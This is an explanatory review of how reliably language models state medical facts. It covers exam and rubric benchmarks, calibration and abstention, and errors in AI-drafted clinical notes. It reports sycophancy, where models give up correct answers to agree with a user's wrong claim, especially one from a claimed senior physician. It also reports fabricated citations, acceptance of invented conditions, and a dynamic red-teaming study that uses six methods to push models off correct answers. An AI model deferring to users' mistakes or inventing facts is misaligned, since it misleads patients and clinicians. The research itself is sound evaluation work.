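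A model can average 89% and still make an error on about 40% of questions (16.4% plus 23.3%, if the two categories don't overlap) because the exam gives credit for each option separately. Each question has four to six options, any number of which can be correct. If a model classifies 89% of options correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all five options right on only $0.89^5$, or 56%, of five-option questions. Random guessing would score about 50% under this scheme, compared with 25% on MedQA.

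The hallucination rates probably understate how often the explanations were false. The examiners reviewed only answers that had lost marks, so they would have missed a false explanation for a correct choice. They also classified errors jointly, so there is no way to tell how often two examiners working independently would agree.

### One fact at a time

Exam questions usually mix recall with reasoning. To isolate recall, *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, a set of 3,000 short statements that a model must label true or false. The statements come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a database that combines many medical vocabularies and records 78 million relations between 3.8 million concepts.

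A relation in UMLS links two concepts, such as a drug that "is contraindicated for" a disease. The researchers took keywords from existing sets of medical questions, looked them up in UMLS and kept 5,820 relations of about 200 types. A language model wrote a sentence template for each type, and people checked the templates. The researchers filled in the templates with the original concepts to make true statements. For each true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the last concept with a random one of the same kind, such as another disease.

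That ratio makes the headline accuracy misleading. Overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \tfrac34\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{false}},$$

so a program that always answered "false" would score 0.75 without knowing any medicine. The GPT models averaged 0.83, and the Llama-3 models averaged 0.68, which is worse than the program. A fairer summary is the plain average of the two accuracies, for which always answering "false" scores 0.50. The last column of this table adds that average to the published figures.

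| Model or family | Overall | True statements | False statements | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT series | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 series | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MeLLaMA 13B (medical) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 series | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3 series | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
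| Qwen2.5 series | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Always "false" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Judged by overall accuracy, the Claude 3 models look barely better than a program that ignores the question. They trail the GPT models on this measure only because they accept more false statements as true, and most of the test's statements are false. They match the GPT models on the fairer measure.

In a batch of 100 true and 300 false statements, the GPT models would label 69 of the true statements and 36 of the false ones as true, so about a third of their "true" labels would be wrong. The Llama-3 models would label 39 of the true statements and 69 of the false ones as true, so nearly two-thirds of their "true" labels would be wrong. These proportions depend on the share of statements that are false, which would be different for a clinician's questions.

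The accuracy figures have wide margins of error. The published scores are multiples of 1/100 for true statements and 1/300 for false ones, which suggests that the team scored each model on only 400 of the 3,000 statements. If so, a single model's accuracy on true statements is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

Some of the statements are also strange. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for rejecting the claim that the gastrointestinal tract is the "primary anatomic site" of a tubular adenoma of the extrahepatic bile duct. UMLS lists this as true, but a doctor could reasonably object that the site is the bile duct. The same model accepted a statement that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. This is a real error, but a patient or doctor is unlikely to ask about it. The researchers also created false statements by random replacement and checked them only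 against the relations they had collected, so a few statements labelled false may be true. They estimate the chance of this at below 1%.

Li and colleagues found large differences between categories. Accuracy was 0.95 on proteins and 0.93 on clinical drugs, but 0.55 on hormones and 0.41 on signs and symptoms. If the signs-and-symptoms statements had the usual mix of true and false, the models did much worse on them than a program that always answers "false". The researchers attribute the low scores to rare terms, such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing), and they found that weaker categories tended to contain terms that appear less often in PubMed. This agrees with the evidence on frequency in training text. But their examples also include asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure. There were perhaps 400 statements spread over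 many categories, so a few awkward statements could account for the 0.41.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. So the dataset is more useful for interpreting true-or-false scores than for estimating what a model released in late 2026 can recall.

### Open questions and rubric scores

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is closer to normal chatbot use than a test that asks models to label statements true or false. It contains 5,000 conversations in which the model must write the next reply. According to *Medmarks* (2026), doctors wrote a *rubric* for each conversation, a list of what a good reply should do or avoid, with 48,562 different criteria in all. A rubric might require the reply to send the patient to an emergency department. Another model, GPT-4.1, checked each reply against its rubric. Its judgments matched doctors' judgments about as often as doctors' judgments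 matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, covers requests from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations with clinicians to 525 tasks, which include advice on patients, documentation and research. In about a third of the tasks, doctors were trying to make a model fail, according to the abstract on Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results. OpenAI also had doctors in the matching specialty answer every task, with web access and no time limit.

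The best system in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.4 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59, ahead of the doctors. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) lists 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7, 46.2 for GPT-5 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Putting GPT-5.4 into the clinical product added about 11 points, compared with about 2 for moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The top score therefore reflects the product as much as the facts stored in the model.

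A reply can lose points for omissions, failing to ask a necessary question or being hard to follow, even if every fact in it is right, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that 48% of the answers were correct. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy the rubric, so the benchmark adjusts scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. The testing software can also affect scores. *MDIA* warns that the public reference code passes only the user's last message to the model, although the rubric may depend on earlier messages.

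In June 2026, the general chatbot GPT-5.5 Instant also scored higher than doctors' written answers on this kind of test in all five categories that OpenAI measured, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. More than 230 million people a week were then asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

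Rubric scores combine many qualities, so smaller studies in which experts check the facts directly are still useful. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Four of 11 answers from Copilot and four of 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. No answer was potentially harmful. A chatbot with no errors in only 11 answers could still have a true error rate above 20%.

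On drug facts, omission seems to be a bigger problem than error. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Copilot and Gemini on patients' questions about cancer tablets. The answers were highly accurate, even for recently approved drugs, but only moderately complete. An incomplete list of side effects may look as trustworthy to patients as a full one, because they can't see what is missing.

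Some chatbots still cite papers that don't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* checked the references in chatbot answers about rosacea, a skin condition, and found that 18–50% of ChatGPT-5.2's and 10–58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids made-up citations but leaves readers without a source to check.

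### The "highly problematic" fifth

A widely reported study, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, suggests that chatbots are far less reliable than these results imply. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, as HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports. Houston's Irish Times article, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (2026), gives the latter figure as a fifth.

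Tiller's team counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They chose topics where misinformation is common (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad answers. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives examples, including whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has such benefits, and Jia and colleagues found that models support debunked claims more often when a question takes them for granted.

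The form of the question also mattered. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, 40 of the highly problematic answers were responses to open-ended questions, which leaves only about 9 for questions with a fixed set of answers, the kind exams use. So the study gives a reason to distrust exam scores as a guide to how models answer in ordinary conversation.

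The study can't show that a fifth of chatbot answers are dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their deliberately difficult questions may have exaggerated the problem. They collected the answers in February 2025, so the 2026 news coverage described chatbots that their makers had already replaced.

### Changing the question

A model that has learned a fact should still give it when someone changes a detail that doesn't affect the answer, a property called *robustness*. For example, Glucophage is a brand name for metformin, so a model should give the same eGFR limit for both. A tester can also replace the correct option in an exam question with "none of the above". A model that has worked out the answer should choose the new option, while one that picks the most familiar option will get the question wrong.

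A fixed set of altered questions can end up in the training data, just as the original exam can. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, instead used *dynamic red-teaming*, in which one AI system attacks another and adapts to its replies. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, starting with MedQA.

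The first, mild change was to tell the models that more than one option could be correct, although each question still had one right answer. A model that knew the answers should have scored nearly the same, but the median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four models stayed above 90%, while Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 each lost more than 35 points.

The main test used 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The attacking system had up to five rounds to make the model change to a wrong answer, and it could use only six methods: adding more wrong options, adding a distracting story, inserting a measurement that no living patient could have, negating an answer, inverting the question or planting a misleading hint. The median model ended up wrong on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 69%.

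The 94% figure measures how often a determined attacker succeeds, not how often a model misleads an ordinary user. The attacker could see the model's previous replies, use them to choose its next method, and stop as soon as one worked. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. If each attack independently had a 60% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in three rounds would be $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. Some answers would probably have changed even without an attack, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly once.

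Even so, 60% per attack would be very high, and some of the attacks resemble things that happen in a clinic, where patients tell irrelevant stories and staff mistype measurements. Pan and colleagues found much the same with open questions. They tested the six strongest models on 192 HealthBench cases, on which the best model, o3, scored only 42%. For each case, the attacker chose a rubric criterion that the model had met and rewrote the case to make the model fail it. This worked 76% of the time on average.

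In these tests, the models seem more likely to have learned the facts but given them up too easily than to have memorised the exam questions. Pan's group suggests that memorisation may explain the high exam scores, but the results don't show this, because a person who knows the right answer can also change it after a misleading hint. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested memorisation more directly, on newer models, and found that accuracy held up on questions the models couldn't reconstruct.

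### What changes when the model can look things up

All the exam scores above are *closed-book*, meaning that the model could use only its stored knowledge. Li and colleagues repeated their true-or-false test with retrieval, using a standard keyword search to find relevant documents and adding them to each prompt. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 84.75% to 96.5%, mostly because its accuracy on true statements rose from 64% to 99%.

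This open-book test was unusually easy because the documents were the same UMLS facts the researchers had used to write the statements, so a model only had to find a matching sentence. A retrieval system in a hospital would have to search long guidelines that word the fact differently and may disagree with each other.

Retrieval didn't make the weaker models reliable. With the documents in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 62% of the true statements. GPT-4o reached 99% with the same search method, so the necessary fact was almost certainly in the documents and the smaller model failed to use it. The score of the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 56% to 34.5%. With documents to read, it labelled almost everything true, so it rejected only 14% of the false statements.

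Li, Dhal and colleagues ran a more realistic comparison for the *MetaHarmonizer* project. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025, match informal descriptions of diseases and traits from the UK Biobank health study to standard terms in a catalogue called the Experimental Factor Ontology. The model worked first from memory, then with all 17,638 allowed terms in its prompt.

| Result | From memory | With the full list |
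|---|---|---|
| Correct term | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Hallucinated term | 34.5% | 6.0% |
| Remainder | 10.6% | 30.3% |

The list removed most of the invented terms, and accuracy improved by about 9 points. But the remainder (the last row, found by subtraction from 100%) nearly tripled. If every invented term counted as an error, most of this remainder must be real terms that don't fit the description. In that case, for every invented term replaced by a correct one, about two were replaced by real but wrong ones.

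This may be a bad trade in some settings. A computer can catch an invented term by checking whether it is in the catalogue, but a real term for the wrong disease will pass the same check. So a fall in the hallucination rate doesn't mean an equal fall in harm, and anyone evaluating a retrieval system should also ask for its accuracy.

The researchers' own specialised search tool got 83.0% of the descriptions right on the same catalogue. It compares each description with the catalogue's terms and their synonyms, and it can only return a term that exists. Although Claude was given the whole catalogue, only the tool was right on 24.4% of descriptions, and only Claude was right on 5.2%.

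Both experiments used correct documents, but chatbots that search the web can retrieve misleading ones. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading pages from private clinics, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Stem cells were also among the topics on which Tiller's team found the worst answers.

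## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

Even with the right document in its prompt, a model sometimes gets a medical fact wrong. The error does less harm if the output also shows doubt, because a pharmacist who can see that a metformin limit is shaky will look it up. Someone who can't inspect the model's hidden states still has four possible warning signs:

- *Token probability* is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Some companies supply it along with the text.
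- *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model produces when asked how sure it is.
- *Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question several times.
- *Refusal* is an output such as "I don't know" in place of an answer.

Only a minority of studies report calibration at all, according to the review *Large language models in healthcare*.

### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

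The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, with more weight on fuller bins. For $n$ answers in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

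Suppose three models each answer 100 dosing questions and get 80 right, and a pharmacist checks every answer in which the model's confidence is below 90% (the figures are invented).

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers to check | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% on 50 answers (49 right), 62% on 50 (31 right) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 95% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 20 |
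| C | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |

Models A and B would get the same exam score, but the pharmacist would pass on one wrong dose from A and 20 from B. Model C has a perfect ECE, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this case. The *Brier score* penalises both poor calibration and confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

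### Asking the model how sure it is

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model was asked to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The last column of this table adds the expected calibration error (ECE) each model would have had if it had always rated its certainty at 100, which is its error rate.

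| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always "100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but its ratings were hardly better calibrated than if it had rated its confidence at 100 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was about half as large, at 0.060. Its true error may be slightly lower, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero by chance.

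Calibration also varied by specialty. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The researchers didn't control for difficulty, so the preventive medicine questions may just have been harder.

ECE doesn't show whether a model states lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, using nine models from 2024 or earlier and 2,522 MedQA questions. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70.

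Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy in answers meant for patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that 88.4% of the worst-rated answers came with high confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124.

### Token probability

On a multiple-choice question, token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter it chooses. Bentegeac and colleagues found that, for each of the same nine models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 and was highest for GPT-4o. It worked less well in less accurate models, and on a Chinese licensing exam the AUROC fell to 0.56 for the small Phi-3-Mini. The team had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their makers did not supply token probabilities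 at the time.

Token probabilities are usually too high, but this is fairly easy to correct. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models and found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.242 and 0.486. *Temperature scaling*, which divides the scores of all the options by one constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced this error by 82–93%. It brings the probabilities closer together but keeps the options in the same order, so the model makes as many mistakes as before. The better model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got 44% of the English questions wrong.

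Li and colleagues drew calibration curves for their one-hop true-or-false statements. They sorted each model's answers into 20 equal-width bins and plotted average confidence against accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Of the two medical models, Meditron 7B was overconfident between 0.4 and 0.8, while MeLLaMA 13B stayed close to the diagonal above 0.5.

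The shape of these curves is not very reliable. With perhaps 400 statements per model, an average bin holds 20, and chance alone could move its accuracy by about 20 percentage points either way.

Token probability is harder to use when the answer is free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity". The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were almost certain to follow once it was in place, so the average probability across the five tokens was 0.754.

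### Agreement across repeated answers

The lung cancer drug sotorasib targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. A model asked several times for this target may answer "G12C" in some runs and "G12D" in others. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) calls such arbitrary errors *confabulations* and describes how to detect them by measuring how much the answers vary.

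The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Below 30" and "when eGFR is under 30" are the same answer to the metformin question. The researchers therefore had another language model check each pair of answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other. The *semantic entropy* of a question $x$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x),$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. If token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group works about as well. Suppose ten runs of the metformin question give seven answers that mean 30, two that mean 45 and one that means 60. The semantic entropy is then 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30.

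Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one biomedical set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. A version that compared the answers' wording instead of their meaning scored 0.691. The models date from 2023 and have at most 70 billion parameters. The method also requires generating ten extra answers to each question and comparing them.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating confidence and found that none was best in every test. They asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 for diagnoses, revealing each case in steps from 1% to 100% of the information. Methods based on agreement worked best on MedQA cases with the options removed, while stated confidence worked best on conversations between doctors and patients. With Llama 3.1, one measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 on MedQA but only 0.501 on synthetic patients,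 which is no better than guessing.

A model's stated confidence may correlate well with accuracy in conversations because it rises as the patient reveals more. The correlation was as high as 0.989, but it was calculated from averages at just six levels of information. A model could reach that correlation and still be just as confident in its wrong diagnoses as in its right ones at any given level.

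Ren's team also built a method that checks for missing information. It retrieves the usual symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and marks each one as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model then uses those marks to produce a confidence score. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored only 30 because the decisive symptoms were missing. This method performed best on all three sets of cases, and its list of missing symptoms can guide what to ask next.

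### Errors the model repeats

If all ten answers wrongly put the metformin limit at 45, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar's group does not claim that semantic entropy can detect such consistent errors. They are likely wherever the training text repeats a mistake, such as an outdated guideline or a popular health myth.

Repeated wrong answers are also common. In some data sets, when a model's answers to a question all agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time, according to *Semantic Energy* (2025). *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, across seven data sets, none of them specifically medical, 39% to 99% of hallucinated responses came from questions where every sample had the same meaning. Token probability caught some of the errors that semantic entropy missed, but 21% to 56% of these repeated errors had a lower uncertainty score than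 the typical correct answer.

This problem is probably worse in medicine, because common diseases dominate the training text. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the model's answers should vary, but it answers flu nearly every time. This consistency comes from how often flu appeared in the training text rather than from anything about the patient.

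### Diseases and devices that don't exist

In a *false-premise test*, researchers ask a model about something invented, such as a fictitious syndrome, and check whether it treats the invention as real. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated test, sign or condition, and had doctors check them. Six models elaborated on the fabrication in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Making the models always choose their most probable token did not significantly reduce this, so random sampling doesn't seem to be the cause.

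Newer models don't necessarily do better. In the same kind of test, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 accepted the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI reported that hallucinations on medical questions fell from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5, according to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* Both results can be true, because a model may rarely introduce a false fact itself but still accept one from its user.

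It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the six-model study as unlike real-world use because the study misrepresents facts on purpose. But in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Omar points out that accidental errors also mislead the models. A misheard drug name in a dictated note could have the same effect as an invented one.

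In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) separated errors by their likely consequences. In May and June 2026, they asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which included something that doesn't exist. Twenty asked about the invention directly, and 25 mentioned it among real details, for example by listing a fictitious bracket system beside real ones. Any description of an invented item as real is wrong, so the researchers didn't need experts to agree on the right answer to these questions.

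They assigned errors to three tiers:

- *Clinical* errors could change treatment, such as a description of an invented protocol or a wrong number. They appeared in 65 of the 500 replies (13.0%).
- *Operational* errors, such as specifications for an invented appliance, would waste staff time. They appeared in 98 replies (19.6%).
- *Epistemic* errors, such as an untraceable citation, make a claim harder to check. They appeared in 420 replies (84.0%).

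| Model | Any hallucination | Any, ignoring citation checks that failed to run | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The overall rates mostly reflect how each model cites papers. Llama gave 10.8 citations per reply, and the researchers could not find 48.9% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per reply, and they could not find 15.8%. In the clinical tier, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 27 points to 6, and no two models differed by more than chance could explain. The study was too small to show that the models are equally safe, since it had only a 56% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

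The 13% also depends on how the researchers defined a clinical error. The figure would be 24.8% if they had counted invented appliances, and 43.6% under their broadest definition. Invented appliances arguably are clinical errors, because a dentist could plan treatment around a bracket that doesn't exist.

Replies contained a clinical error 26.7% of the time when the question had a false premise, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, under which an invented protocol could count as an error only if the question had a false premise.

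Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt in 42.2% of its replies to questions with false premises, and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%. A program identified these replies by searching for 36 kinds of doubtful wording, so it would have missed any reply that firmly rejected the premise in words not on its list. Wrong numbers appeared at about the same rate in replies with doubtful wording (one of 57) as in replies without it (six of 443), but seven errors are too few to establish whether such wording helps to identify them.

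### Agreeing with a user's mistake

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, even when that view is wrong. *When helpfulness backfires* links it to putting helpfulness ahead of accuracy. A researcher can measure it by asking a neutral question, repeating the question with a suggested wrong diagnosis, and counting how many correct answers become incorrect. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* calls this change *regressive sycophancy*.

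The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that on EchoBench, a test that uses medical images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. The rate was above 95% for specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med, though some of those failures came from not following instructions. Models were most likely to give up a correct answer when the user claimed to be a senior physician. A model that defers to senior doctors would be of little use to a hospital that wants a second opinion on their decisions.

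The two general-purpose models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at resisting a user's false beliefs. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes work by Christophe and colleagues in which larger models were more resistant. In the same work, models that reason before answering sometimes built a justification for the user's false belief, which may make the wrong answer harder to spot.

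Sycophancy probably also makes agreement between repeated answers a less reliable check for errors. The user's mistaken claim is in the prompt every time, so the answers are likely to share the same error.

### What abstention costs

Developers could make models abstain when they are unsure. A short warning in the prompt reduces errors in false-premise tests. Omar and colleagues found that it lowered the average error rate across six models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. In their later test, it lowered GPT-5's rate from 65% to 7.67%. These figures measure only the benefit. A warning to distrust unfamiliar terms could also make a model reject a real but rare disease, so a fair test would include such diseases.

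For ordinary exam questions, it is possible to estimate both the benefit and the cost. Bentegeac and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers fell above the best cut-off for each signal, and Mariya reports the error rate when a model answers only the 20% of questions on which it is most confident. Scaled to 1,000 questions, their results look like this:

| Model and rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
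|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers everything | 1,000 | 110 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, cut-off on stated confidence | 616 | 29 | 303 |
| GPT-4o, cut-off on token probability | 717 | 14 | 187 |
| Phi-3-Mini, answers everything | 1,000 | 435 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini, cut-off on token probability | 301 | 52 | 316 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers everything | 1,000 | 439 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most confident 20% only | 200 | 20 | 381 |

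If GPT-4o leaves a question unanswered whenever its token probability falls below a cut-off, it avoids 96 of its 110 errors but leaves 283 questions for someone else to deal with, about two-thirds of which it would have got right. That may suit a hospital pharmacy with staff to spare, but not a patient with nobody else to ask. The small models do worse. Phi-3-Mini would leave 70% of the questions unanswered and still get one in six of the rest wrong.

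A model can also narrow down the answer instead of withholding it. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to return a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate. Mariya found that the actual rate was within 0.6 percentage points of the chosen one. But to include the right answer 90% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B had to return 63% of the options on average, or two to three out of four.

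In Guan and colleagues' test of revised guidelines, GPT-4o often chose "I don't know". When it did choose a recommendation, it gave current advice 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5, which rarely refused. GPT-4o seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

Training could encourage models to signal when they may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers more than blank ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that stated confidence tends to be poorly calibrated without further training. Its researchers knew of no earlier method for training medical image-reading models to state their confidence more accurately.

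A model needs some signal of which answers are doubtful, however it learns to abstain. In the table, GPT-4o's cut-off was a token probability that rounds to 100%, so the model had given almost all the probability to each of the 14 wrong answers that remained. A higher cut-off would remove few of these errors without also withholding many more correct answers.

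## Errors in clinical notes and summaries

When a language model writes a discharge summary, the facts have to match what happened to that patient, so a sentence can be medically sound and still be false. Many clinicians now use *AI scribes*, programs that transcribe a consultation and use a language model to draft the note, which the clinician then checks and signs.

### How an error gets into a note

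A model's token probabilities depend on both the record in the prompt and the patterns in its weights. If the chart gives an eGFR of 25, "25" normally becomes by far the most likely number. If the chart gives no figure, or noise obscures it on the recording, the model fills the gap with whatever usually comes next in this kind of note. Medical knowledge can make this worse, because a model that has learned how emergency visits usually end is more likely to write that the patient should see their family doctor within a week when nobody said so.

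An AI scribe can also replace a true entry with a more typical one. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound to take medication histories. The scribe got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%), but one error was recording a prawn allergy as "nil known". It also recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Both combinations exist and both treat urinary problems in men, so a pharmacist would have little reason to query the wrong one. According to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, staff who tried a different scribe in outpatient clinics noticed that it similarly tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features.

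Models also add findings that have no basis in the record. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for small models that summarised reports of operations to remove clots from arteries in the brain. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. The researchers suspect that models combine terms incorrectly because these reports repeat them often and use many similar names for vessel segments (M1, A1, P2).

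Shorthand that is rare or ambiguous in the training text causes another kind of error. In The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah of the US hospital group Providence gives the example of "ASA 325 mg qd", which means 325 mg of aspirin every day. "ASA" can also refer to an assessment that anaesthetists use.

Omissions arise differently, because every summary leaves out most of its source. The model must select what matters, and a detail that is trivial for most patients may be crucial for a particular patient. A scribe also misses anything that nobody says aloud. The nursing researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that this includes examination findings a clinician notices but doesn't describe.

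### One hundred emergency visits

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. The researchers asked each model to turn each note into a discharge summary without adding anything that wasn't in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. They called a false statement an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct information, and a hallucination if it didn't.

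| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

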